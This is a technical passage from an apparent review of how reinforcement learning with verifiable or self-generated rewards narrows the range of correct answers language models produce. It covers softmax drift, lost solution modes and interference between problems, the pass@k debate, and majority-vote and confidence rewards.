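An answer that nobody sampled keeps its logit. Its probability can still change, because the softmax divides everything by a new total. Call that total Z′:

Z′ = Σ π_i × exp(change in z_i)

Every unsampled answer, correct or not, loses probability if Z′ is above 1 and gains probability if it is below 1. Fan and colleagues obtain the same expression, with 1/β in place of η, as the best policy for a penalised objective estimated from one group. They also prove that Z′ exceeds 1 whenever the group contains both right and wrong answers and the least likely sampled correct answer is more probable than the most likely sampled wrong one. This condition typically holds for problems the model already handles well.

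At 90% accuracy, the five-answer policy gives the three correct answers probabilities of about 10%, 51% and 29%, and the two wrong ones 5% each. If a group of four samples contains the second answer three times and a wrong answer once, their advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. With η = 1, the logit of the second answer rises by 0.43 and that of the sampled wrong answer falls by 0.43, so Z′ is 1.26. Accuracy rises to 93.5%, but the first answer drops from 10% to 7.9% and the third from 29% to 23% because neither was sampled.

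Early in training the effect can go the other way. Suppose training starts from the original probabilities and a group contains the first answer once, one wrong answer twice and the other wrong answer once. Most of the change comes from lowering the probability of likely mistakes, so Z′ is 0.96. The second answer rises from 22% to 23% and the third from 18% to 18.8%, although the group contained neither.

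An answer with a probability of 10% is missing from 66% of groups of four and from 19% of groups of sixteen. When it appears in a mixed group, it gets a boost that, on average, roughly offsets its losses when it is missing, apart from the drift already described. Sampling noise by itself therefore doesn't favour any answer, but it makes the ratio uneven, and the drift then enlarges any imbalance.

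Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, isolated this effect in a simulated policy over 300 complete responses. Two correct modes contained 20 responses each and started with equal probability. In 50 runs at each group size (8, 16 and 32), their probabilities drifted apart, generally further with smaller groups. In the limit of infinitely many samples, the probabilities stayed equal.

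Fan and colleagues saw the same thing in a small classifier for which both "Cat" and "Persian" were correct labels for a Persian cat. During training, the classifier always settled on one label, and chance early on determined which. Larger groups and normalised advantages delayed this but did not prevent it. Momentum and AdamW, a widely used optimiser that also accumulates past gradients, typically sped it up.

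So the correct answer that training favours may not be the one the base model was most likely to give. A correct answer that starts out much more likely than the others will usually dominate, but when several start out about equally likely, the outcome is largely chance, and two training runs from the same base model could settle on different methods.

### Why a vanished answer rarely returns

An answer earns credit directly only if it appears in a group. With K samples per group, an answer whose probability is well below 1/K has a chance of appearing of roughly K times that probability. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* treats an answer as effectively unable to recover once its probability falls below 1/K.

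Li and colleagues tested whether lost modes recover in 900 simulated runs, with β at 0.01 or 0.05 and sometimes with one mode starting smaller than the other. In 832 runs, at least one correct mode fell below one expected sample per group within 1,000 steps. It rose back above that level within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs. More might have recovered given longer, and the simulated responses share no parameters, so training on one problem could not restore a method lost on another. Even so, the typical lost mode was still shrinking towards zero rather than staying near the threshold.

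The KL penalty helps little here, although in the exact version it eventually restores the balance. Its push on a logit also contains the factor π. In the five-answer example, a correct answer that has fallen from 10% to 0.1% gets a push of less than 0.01β, far weaker than the pushes on the common answers. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the usual direction of the KL penalty, which adds almost no penalty in regions where the policy now puts very little probability.

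Tied rewards are another obstacle. Once the policy is nearly always right, most groups of sampled answers contain only correct ones, which all get the same reward, so a rare correct answer in such a group is not reinforced.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) gives a more optimistic account of long training. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, and the paper argues that once the common tokens have stabilised, updates can shift towards tokens with low initial probability but high reward. This is plausible when the rare option is better than the common one, for instance when it solves problems on which the usual method fails. It doesn't help a rare option that is only as good as the common one, because both earn the same reward.

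### How one problem affects another

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update from one problem also changes its answers to others. The dot product of gradients measures this influence across problems too. If two problems need the same theorem, training on one will often help with the other, but it can also narrow the range of methods the model uses on the other.

Fan and colleagues call this semantic coupling. Their analysis treats the network as linear around its current parameters and assumes that related prompts have aligned gradients. Under those conditions, an update can raise the score of a sampled mode on a related prompt much more than that of an unsampled mode, so the unsampled mode loses probability when the softmax rescales. To illustrate this, they trained the cat classifier only on Persian inputs. Its accuracy on Siamese inputs fell faster when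 the two kinds of input were more alike and when groups were larger.

In that experiment, the checker gave "Siamese" a reward of 0 on every Persian input, so training taught the classifier to avoid that label. The result shows that learning to avoid a label on some inputs can carry over to inputs where that label is correct, but it doesn't show that a correct alternative disappears merely because it was never sampled.

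Nguyen and colleagues looked for such effects in language models, including two Qwen2.5-Math models. They drew four solutions per training problem from the base model and tracked the probability of the correct ones through 500 steps of GRPO without a penalty. That probability fell, and each update had a growing influence on problems outside its batch. Checkpoints with larger falls in the probability of known correct solutions also tended to have larger falls in pass@128. They call this negative interference.

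The probability of particular texts can fall even when the model still solves the problem in the same way, because it may word the solution differently. The correlation between this probability and pass@128 across checkpoints makes a real loss more likely, but the two could also be correlated just because both decline during training.

Nguyen and colleagues add that problems the model never solves contribute nothing to the updates, which is true of GRPO. They also say that easily solved problems dominate the updates. This needs a qualification, because by Bay and Yearick's formula problems the model always solves contribute nothing either, and the strongest updates come from problems it solves about half the time.

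The Qwen2.5-Math models can reason either in ordinary language or by writing code, and the share of solutions in code steadily shrank during training. At the start, ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, but code was more accurate on Minerva, a separate benchmark where performance then declined.

This was not a tie in average reward. Two correct answers get equal rewards, but a method that succeeds 90% of the time earns more on average than one that succeeds 80% of the time. As long as training doesn't close that gap, it has the same effect as a difference in graded scores, and a gap of 0.1 is large compared with a β of 0.01. Right-or-wrong rewards can therefore favour one method on the training problems because it succeeds more often there. Since the model uses the same parameters for other problems, the preference then carries over to problems where it does harm.

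Huang and colleagues go further and prove that GRPO and two related methods will, with high probability, lead a model to put nearly all its probability for a problem on one strategy. Their theorem requires a very small learning rate, long answers, and accuracy that stays strictly between 0 and 100%. The result is asymptotic and gives no figure for how much of its probability a particular model will put on one strategy.

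### When the model cannot represent the filtered model

The discussion so far assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over outputs. Dymetman argues that a real network may be unable to represent the filtered model. To match it, the network must multiply the base model's probability for each next token by the chance that the base model would reach a correct answer from there, then rescale the results so they sum to one. For a hard proof, this means judging at every token how promising the argument is, which is far harder than memorising one correct answer.

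If no available policy can match the filtered model, the best-scoring policies tend to concentrate on a few reliable answers as β falls.

Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The base model generates a correct sequence about 35% of the time and can use both earlier symbols to generate the third. The trained policy can use only the second symbol, so it cannot directly match the third to the first. He computed every gradient exactly, which rules out sampling noise.

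| β | What the trained policy produces |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 in 37% of cases, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%) and 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

Limited capacity explains the result at β = 0.2. A policy that cannot retain the first symbol can still produce a correct sequence by repeating the previous symbol at each step, which yields 000, 111 and 222. The filtered model would give the other six correct sequences a combined probability of about 49%.

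It doesn't explain the final step from three sequences to one. A policy that always copies is right whichever symbol it starts with, so it can produce all three sequences. Using all three also keeps it closer to the base model than writing only 000, which earns it a higher score at any small β. The final step must therefore come from the path that gradient ascent takes. Dymetman's results support this reading. A policy that could see both earlier symbols, and so could represent the filtered model, still collapsed at small β when training began from the base model. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

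It is unclear how much limited capacity matters in a large language model. A large model can represent far more than this toy policy, but recognising a promising half-finished proof is also much harder than remembering one symbol.

### With a reward model instead

Most of these causes don't depend on ties. PPO with a reward model also learns from the policy's own samples, so common answers get larger pushes. Suppose the three correct answers score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, as in the earlier graded example. The average reward at the start is 0.442. The push on the second answer is 0.22 × 0.458, or 0.101, and the push on the first is only 0.10 × 0.558, or 0.056, so the best answer initially loses ground to a more common one. The exact version eventually corrects this, which it would not do if the rewards were tied. As the average approaches 0.9, the second answer's advantage shrinks to zero while the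 first answer's stays positive, so the first answer overtakes the second.

Small groups, shared parameters and limited capacity can all narrow a policy trained with a reward model too. Standard DPO is a partial exception because it doesn't train on the policy's own samples, so it doesn't reinforce an answer more just because the policy produces it often. Its updates still spread between prompts through shared parameters.

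When equally good answers get the same reward, which one wins is arbitrary. Such ties also affect when training stops, because GRPO makes no change when a checker marks a whole group of answers correct. A reward model might instead give half of that group 0.81 and the other half 0.80. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers had been wrong.

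## What happens to alternative answers in models trained with automatic checkers?

After training with an automatic checker, a model may solve a problem as reliably as before but always give the same correct answer. It may also stop solving some problems, however many attempts it gets. Most of the published debate is about problems the model can no longer solve, because pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) can detect them on any benchmark with an answer key. The loss of alternative correct answers is harder to study because the checker has to distinguish one correct answer from another.

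### Several correct answers to one problem

ModeBench has checkers of this kind for five types of problem. The last column gives the average number of known modes per problem at the easiest of its five difficulty levels.

| Domain | Task | Correct answers share a mode if they... | Known modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Fill in missing colours so that no neighbours match | use the same colours in the same places | 6.3 |
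| Countdown | Combine the given numbers to hit a target | do the same calculation, whatever the order of terms | 4.5 |
| Python | Write a one-line function that returns a proper divisor of each of four numbers | return the same four divisors | 229 |
| MathIR | Choose operations that isolate x in an equation | pass through the same intermediate equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits | use the same ingredients | 18 |

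d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 384 problems per domain. It went through the problems eight times and sampled 16 answers on each visit. They did this with five random seeds and three objectives: GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and MaxRL, which gives each success more weight when successes are rare. On 128 new problems per domain, the chance that two correct answers differed was lower after training in 14 of the 15 combinations of domain and objective. Python shows the starkest loss. The model solved 73 of the 128 problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

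This measure can only be calculated for problems that the model answers correctly at least twice, and training changes which problems those are. The drop could therefore come from averaging over a different set of problems, but a follow-up test largely rules this out. The test used 64 answers per problem in graph colouring and PantryPlan, and included only problems that the model solved at least twice both before and after training. With Dr. GRPO, diversity still fell in all 30 runs (three models, two domains and five seeds).

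More random sampling did not bring back the alternatives either. Using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained with Dr. GRPO, d'Aliberti and colleagues varied the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 2 (higher values flatten the next-token probabilities, and lower values sharpen them). The chance that two correct graph colourings differed never rose above about 2%.

The Python figures depend more than the others on what counts as a different answer. For the number 18, returning 2 and returning 9 are separate modes, although both come from the same factorisation. The prompts in all five domains also call for an answer without reasoning. So these experiments show that RLVR narrows the set of answers, but they don't test whether a model that reasons at length first would narrow in the same way.

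d'Aliberti and colleagues also ran the three easier levels on seven leading models of 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. These models nearly always found a correct answer, and it was usually the same one. Their effective number of modes, computed here as 1 / Σ q² over the shares of correct answers, averaged between 1.17 and 1.47. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every third-level graph correctly in all eight attempts, but 95% of pairs of answers to the same graph were identical. An even spread over the valid colourings would have given about 19%. On 32 third-level Python problems it had 512 attempts each and found, on average, 1.34 of roughly 355 possible modes.

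This concentration can't be attributed to RLVR on current evidence, because developers train such models on a mixture of worked examples, preferences and checkers, and nobody has published the same measurements for these models at each stage. Some of the concentration also comes from the prompt. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed the hints from the MathIR prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost one more mode per eight correct answers.

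The favourite answer also differs between models. For all 21 pairs of models, combining four answers from each model gave more modes than eight answers from a single model did on average. This fits the earlier finding that chance partly determines which of several tied answers becomes the favourite, though these models also differ in their data and design.

### Where in an answer the alternatives disappear

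A model could stop producing an alternative answer because it no longer begins that solution, or because it begins it but fails to complete it correctly. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, distinguished between these possibilities using Countdown, where a program can list every solution. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and also examined public checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from GRPO training of its instruction-tuned version. They sampled 320 attempts per problem and measured the share of listed solutions that appeared at least once.

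| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

Whether the PPO run lost coverage of solutions depends on the starting point. It lost two thirds of its coverage after step 50, but still ended slightly ahead of the base model. Zhou and Li prefer to measure from step 50 because fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs were in a valid format, so its low score mostly reflects formatting. That is reasonable, but it means the run first made many solutions reachable and then lost most of them.

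Part of the later fall comes from problems that the model stopped solving. Zhou and Li excluded those by looking only at the 58 problems that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275. The model's coverage of solutions to these problems still fell from 56% to 29%.

They then split each solution at its first operation. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, one group of solutions begins by multiplying 4 by something. The chance of solving the problem that way is

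P(start with 4 ×) × P(finish correctly, having started with 4 ×)

Zhou and Li took 1,530 correct solutions written by their program and measured how likely each was at steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run. Between those steps, the log-probability fell by an average of 4.50 per token up to the first operator and 0.28 per token after it. A typical early token became about 90 times less likely, and a typical later one about 1.3 times less likely. The biggest single drop was at the first number, which largely determines what kind of solution follows. The GRPO series had the same pattern, with falls of 8.08 and 0.71.

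The next test gave the model the opening of a solution. Given a line such as "Let me try: 4 *", the step-275 model completed a correct solution of that type 21% of the time, compared with 2% without an opening. Part of this increase is automatic, because the opening fixes the first step. The comparison with the step-50 model is more informative. That model succeeded only 11% of the time with the same openings, so training had made the model better at finishing solutions that it now rarely began.

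The same holds for openings that had disappeared. Zhou and Li found 28 openings that the model used at step 50 but not once in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied these openings, the success rate was 48% at step 50 and 53% at step 275, a difference well within sampling error.

Asking for a different method raised the share of solutions found by only about one percentage point. Mixing some of the step-50 parameters back into the later layers of the final model raised the share from 11% to 15% without reducing accuracy. This again suggests that the model kept much of its ability to use other solutions after training.

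Countdown is unusually likely to support this account, because only six to ten tokens of calculation remain after the opening. For longer problems, Zhou and Li compared the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a version of it trained by RLVR. They collected first calculations that had led the base model to correct answers but that the trained model never used. When given these calculations as a start, the trained model reached a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 71% of the time on the harder MATH500.

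One GSM8K problem asks how many cookies Henry baked last year, given how many he has now. Of the base model's 59 correct solutions, 10 worked backwards from the present total. None of the trained model's 64 attempts did, and 53 of them set up the same equation. Across six maths benchmarks, the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 41% in a 14-billion-parameter one. These figures include wrong attempts, so some of the fall may come from fewer mistakes, but in the cookie problem the method that disappeared had produced correct answers.

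### Does the trained model solve fewer problems?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the dispute over lost problems. On six maths benchmarks, it compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Smaller tests on programming and on maths problems with images had similar results.

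Yue and colleagues also followed a single training run. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell as training went on.

With so many attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't seem to explain the base model's strength, at least on that benchmark.

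Yue and colleagues also conclude more broadly that RLVR makes existing reasoning more likely but doesn't produce new reasoning, though they have less evidence for this. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the trained model solved almost none that the base model could not. The trained model's solutions were also quite predictable to the base model, but the researchers checked this on only two problems.

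Their variations on the training recipe are relevant to the causes discussed earlier. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, as expected if small groups cause some of the narrowing. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. The ideal objective does very little to preserve variety at such a small β, which would explain a lack of benefit but not why pass@128 fell.

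Liu and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and argued that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues reported in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025) that training brought some new correct answers within reach but generally put more out of reach.

Both sides accepted that the pass@k curves really cross, and Yang (2026) tested this in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. Estimates of pass@100 and pass@101 come from the same sampled answers, so their errors are correlated, and separate error bars at each k can't establish a crossing. Yang's test resamples whole problems and requires the trained model to be reliably ahead at one k and reliably behind at a larger one.

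Yang tested nine public RLVR models, four of which Yue and colleagues had also used, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. The test confirmed a crossing for only one model, and that result did not hold after Yang corrected for the number of tests. The crossings may still be real. For the ProRL model, the test had only a 14% chance of confirming a crossing of the size that the data suggested, even with 256 answers to each of 1,000 problems.

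The token limit also mattered. Base models tend to ramble, and an answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, 31% of the base model's answers were cut off, but only 12% of those from DeepScaleR, which was trained from it with RLVR. On the same 1,000 problems, Yang found no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an apparent one at 16,000 and a confirmed one at 32,000.

For a cleaner comparison, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data and allowed 32,000 tokens per answer. The table shows each trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

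| Trained model | Parameters | 1 attempt | 128 attempts | Confirmed crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The model that Liu and colleagues offered as evidence of expansion solves slightly fewer of these problems than its base model when both get 128 attempts. This is evidence against a general expansion in competition maths, but not against gains on other kinds of task. The losses are much smaller than the nine-point loss on Minerva, and the two larger models show no clear loss.

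Yang then asked which problems account for the loss. Training can have opposite effects on problems that were equally hard for the base model. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Its average accuracy on the pair rose from 11% to 41%, but the number of problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from two to one.

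On average, hard problems became easier. The entire loss at large k came from the 2–3% of problems that the base model could solve and the trained model could not. On these, the trained model almost always finished its reasoning normally but repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. Often the base model had already tended to make the same mistake.

These failures are more fundamental than the ones in Countdown. The trained model still failed on most of the lost problems when Yang gave it up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the base model, so a missing opening can't be the whole explanation.

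### How a falling average can hide newly solved problems

Because DeepScaleR had not trained on the 1,060 competition problems, its losses there must have come from updates on other problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated which updates cause such losses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset without a KL penalty, sampling eight answers per problem and making 20 passes through the set.

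Yuan and colleagues start from the observation that training on a problem the model can already solve does little to improve pass@256. If p is the chance of solving the problem in one attempt, pass@k increases with p at the rate k(1 − p)^(k − 1). For k = 256, that rate is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. So once one answer in a group of eight is correct, the problem has probably contributed all it can to pass@256. Further training on it, which they call overtraining, may still raise pass@1, but it also keeps concentrating the model's output distribution.

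During the run, the share of groups with seven or eight correct answers grew from 16% to 64%. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, but accuracy on new problems from the same source levelled off after about five passes. The last three quarters of training, from the fifth pass to the twentieth, barely improved accuracy on two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, and reduced coverage. Average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

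Yuan and colleagues then trained separate models, each using only groups with a particular number of correct answers. Training only on groups with no correct answers raised pass@256 above the base model's on the two harder benchmarks. Groups with more correct answers led to progressively larger declines in pass@256. Since these benchmarks were separate from the training problems, this is fairly direct evidence that training a model on problems it already solves can make it worse at solving others. This is consistent with the interference that Nguyen and colleagues found when they tracked the probability of known correct solutions.

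In this experiment, the model could learn from groups with no correct answers, which GRPO ignores. Each wrong answer got a reward of −1 that the group average did not cancel. The update made the sampled wrong answers less likely, and the freed probability went to all other answers, including correct ones that had not been sampled.

Groups with no successes only discourage wrong answers, and groups with eight successes only reinforce right ones, so the models differed in the kind of update as well as in the difficulty of the problems. The experiment shows that the harmful updates come from groups with successes, but not whether the harm comes from training on solved problems or from reinforcing particular solutions.

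The model may also be able to solve a problem with "no observed success." If it has a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, a group of eight attempts will still contain no correct answer 87% of the time. Many of the useful updates must have come from problems the model could already solve, but only rarely.

Yuan and colleagues developed a less extreme version that gives most weight to groups with no successes, some to groups with one to three, and none to the rest. On MinervaMath, it kept most of the accuracy gain from ordinary training without losing coverage. Its pass@256 was 81.1%, compared with 80.9% for the base model and 77.9% for ordinary training with a similar loss. Its pass@1 was 37.1%, compared with 24.4% for the base model and 38.9% for ordinary training.

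They also counted individual problems, which shows the gains and losses that an average combines. Across three benchmarks, the base model solved 711 of 976 problems at least once in 256 attempts. By the end of ordinary training, the model no longer solved 152 of these but solved 38 of the 265 that the base model had missed. This is a net loss of 114 problems, or 11.7 percentage points.

Gains were more common early in training. After two passes, the model solved 70 of the 265 problems that the base model had failed to solve, but it later lost the ability to solve many of them. A model may therefore have learned to solve new problems during training even if its pass@256 has dropped by the end.

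Some of the gains may be due to luck. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the base model could easily fail in all 256 attempts and an unchanged copy could succeed once in the next 256. Yuan and colleagues calculate that, for any one problem, luck alone would be unlikely to produce a change from no successes to five or more. Only 3 of the 38 gains at the end of training are that large, whereas 32 of the 152 losses are drops from five or more successes to none. If luck were the only cause, gains and losses of this size should be about equally common. The evidence for real losses is therefore much stronger than the evidence for lasting gains.

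On Countdown, Zhou and Li found no problems that the PPO model missed at step 50 but solved at step 275. By then, the model could no longer solve 33 problems it had solved at step 50, even with 2,048 attempts at each.

### How close do models come to a single output?

Some small models end up giving only one output per problem. d'Aliberti and colleagues counted the distinct strings among eight answers to the same Python problem. Before training, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 averaged 7.99. After training with Dr. GRPO, all five runs gave eight identical answers to each problem. One run solved every test problem, but another solved only 17% of them. Groups of identical answers also produce no further updates to the model.

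Larger models kept more of their alternative correct answers. In the same study, the average number of correct modes beyond the first in eight answers fell by 98–99% in the smallest model but by 42–72% in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The task mattered at least as much as model size. In single runs with a 7-billion-parameter model trained with MaxRL, the chance that two correct answers differed ended at 0.1% for Countdown (a number puzzle), 6% for graph colouring and 38% for PantryPlan (making a snack).

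Model size doesn't clearly separate the models that lose the ability to solve some problems from those that don't. Yang's two 7-billion-parameter models showed no such loss, but Yuan and colleagues saw clear losses in a model of that size, and the largest gap that Yue and colleagues highlighted was in a 32-billion-parameter model. These models also differ in their training data, their training methods and how much reasoning they had learned before RLVR.

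Long training narrows a model's answers further when it repeats the same problems. When Yuan and colleagues trained with a loss that puts less weight on correct answers, pass@256 on MinervaMath was 79.4% after 5 passes through the problems and 77.9% after 20, though pass@1 was three points lower after 5. The Countdown run produced its widest range of solutions at step 50, when only one in twenty of its answers was correct. But ProRL's much longer training lowered its score at 128 attempts by only about two points, so the number of steps cannot be the only factor.

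There is little evidence from outside mathematics and puzzles. In programming, Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained models as the number of attempts grew. Yang tested DeepScaleR and ProRL on 542 programming problems with up to 64 attempts and found no confirmed loss when answers were limited to 8,000 tokens. At 2,000 tokens, both models did worse than their base model even with one attempt, because most of their answers were cut off. None of these studies covered essays, advice or other open-ended writing, which is hard to check automatically.

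A model can become more accurate without narrowing. Zhou and Li fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown solutions written by their program instead of rewarding its own attempts. With eight solutions to each training problem, the model found 77% of the possible solutions to new problems. With one, it found 47%, compared with 27% for the final GRPO model. Yang saw a similar contrast in models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while a version fine-tuned on worked solutions stayed ahead throughout. Worked solutions bring in information from outside the model, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training method, but the losses did appear in the models that learned from their own rewarded samples.

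## What happens when the model's own agreement or confidence is the reward?

Developers can also train a model without human feedback or a checker, for example by rewarding the answer it gives most often or the text in which it is most confident. Unlike a right-or-wrong checker, these rewards directly favour a narrower distribution of outputs. Whether this makes the model more accurate depends on how often its most likely answers are right.

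### How to score an answer without a judge

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions without their answers. The model writes 64 solutions to a question, and a program extracts the final answer from each. The most common answer becomes the label. Solutions with that answer receive a reward of 1, all others receive 0, and GRPO updates the model on 32 of the 64 solutions. Training repeats the vote each time it returns to a question, so the label can change. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) instead gives each answer a reward equal to the share of the group's answers that have the same meaning.

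Confidence rewards use the model's next-token probabilities instead. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) writes them in a common form, as a per-token confidence score averaged over the answer and possibly transformed. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with majority voting and with four confidence rewards. The last column of the table shows how each run went wrong.

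| Reward | Score for one sampled answer | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if its final answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Average distance of the next-token distribution from an even spread over the vocabulary | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average entropy of the next-token distribution | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the tokens in the answer | Repetitive text |
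| Probability | Product of the probabilities of those tokens | Very short answers |

The last three failures follow from the reward formulas. The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so every extra token lowers it and short answers tend to score higher. Averaging over the tokens removes this bias, but the policy can raise the average by repeating words that are easy to predict.

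Training for low entropy is called entropy minimisation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also describes one version that fine-tunes the model directly on its own outputs and another that lowers entropy during generation without changing any parameters.

### Why these rewards sharpen

Suppose the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the reference model. The general optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), which here equals π₀(y)^(1/β), so

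g(y) is proportional to π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β)

At β = 1, the optimum squares every probability and then rescales them to sum to 1. At β = 0.1, it raises each probability to the eleventh power before rescaling, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 2,048 times as likely.

In the running five-answer example, the two most common answers are both wrong, and each has a probability of 25%. The table compares this reward with a checker.

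| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Accuracy | Accuracy with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 22% | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 4.6% | 22.4% | 15.0% | 42% | 73% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.002% | 10.8% | 1.2% | 12% | 99.995% |
| β = 0.01 | under 0.0001% | 0.0001% | under 0.0001% | 0.0001% | over 99.99% |

If the two common answers were right and the other three wrong, the same training would raise accuracy from 50% to 88% at β = 0.1. The formula is the same in both cases because it doesn't include whether an answer is correct.

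Many methods compute the reward from the current policy rather than from a frozen copy, which sharpens even more. The average log-probability of the policy's own answers is minus its entropy, so the penalised objective becomes

(1 − β) × Σ π(y) log π(y) + β × Σ π(y) log π₀(y)

For any β below 1, both terms are largest when the policy always gives the base model's most likely answer. So the optimal policy gives a single output even at β = 0.9, whereas with a frozen reward it does so only as β goes to 0.

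For majority voting, He and colleagues prove a similar result. As long as the same answer wins the vote, it gets a reward of 1 and all others get 0, so the optimal policy multiplies the winner's odds by exp(1/β). Their proof then uses this policy as the reference model for the next round. At β = 1, a winner that starts at 25% rises to 48%, 71% and 87% in three ideal rounds and approaches 100% with more. The limit is the base model restricted to the winning answer. This is the same as the filtered model, except that the vote, rather than correctness, determines which answer is kept.

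The theorem assumes that the winner never changes. To test this, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four maths problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. The winner never changed, and its share of the votes rose from between 7% and 15% at first to over 98% after 50 steps.

In the theorem's limit, different solutions that reach the winning answer keep their relative probabilities, but this requires each round to reach its exact optimum. Real training takes ordinary gradient steps, which reinforce common solutions more strongly than rare ones, just as they do with a checker. So voting on final answers directly removes variety in answers, and the gradient steps can then remove variety in the methods used to reach them.

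The result of a vote also depends on which answers count as the same. If the five answers in the example are different graph colourings, one of the wrong ones will probably win. If the three correct answers are different routes to the same number, that number gets 50% of the votes against 25% for each wrong one, so it will usually win. Even then, a reward based on the probability of each text would favour the wrong answers.

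### Can a model improve by trusting itself?

This kind of training adds no outside information about which answers are right. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how it can still help. A language model can easily compute the probability of a given text, but finding its most likely text is a hard search problem. Greedy decoding, which chooses the most likely token at every step, can miss it. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Three equally likely continuations follow A, but only one follows B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a text of probability 0.2, although the text starting with B has probability 0.4.

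If texts that the model rates as likely tend to be good, the model has useful knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely reveals. Training can do the search for likely texts once, so that the model later gives its most likely answer directly. Huang, Block and colleagues call this sharpening. They analyse two methods: fine-tuning on the most likely of N sampled answers, and reinforcement learning with the log-probability reward above.

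Both methods have to find the favourite before they can reinforce it. If its probability is 1%, it appears about once in 100 samples. Huang, Block and colleagues define a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the favourite's probability. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to this coefficient for any method that only samples from the base model and reads its probabilities. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid this dependence for some classes of model, though the proof covers models much simpler than a neural network.

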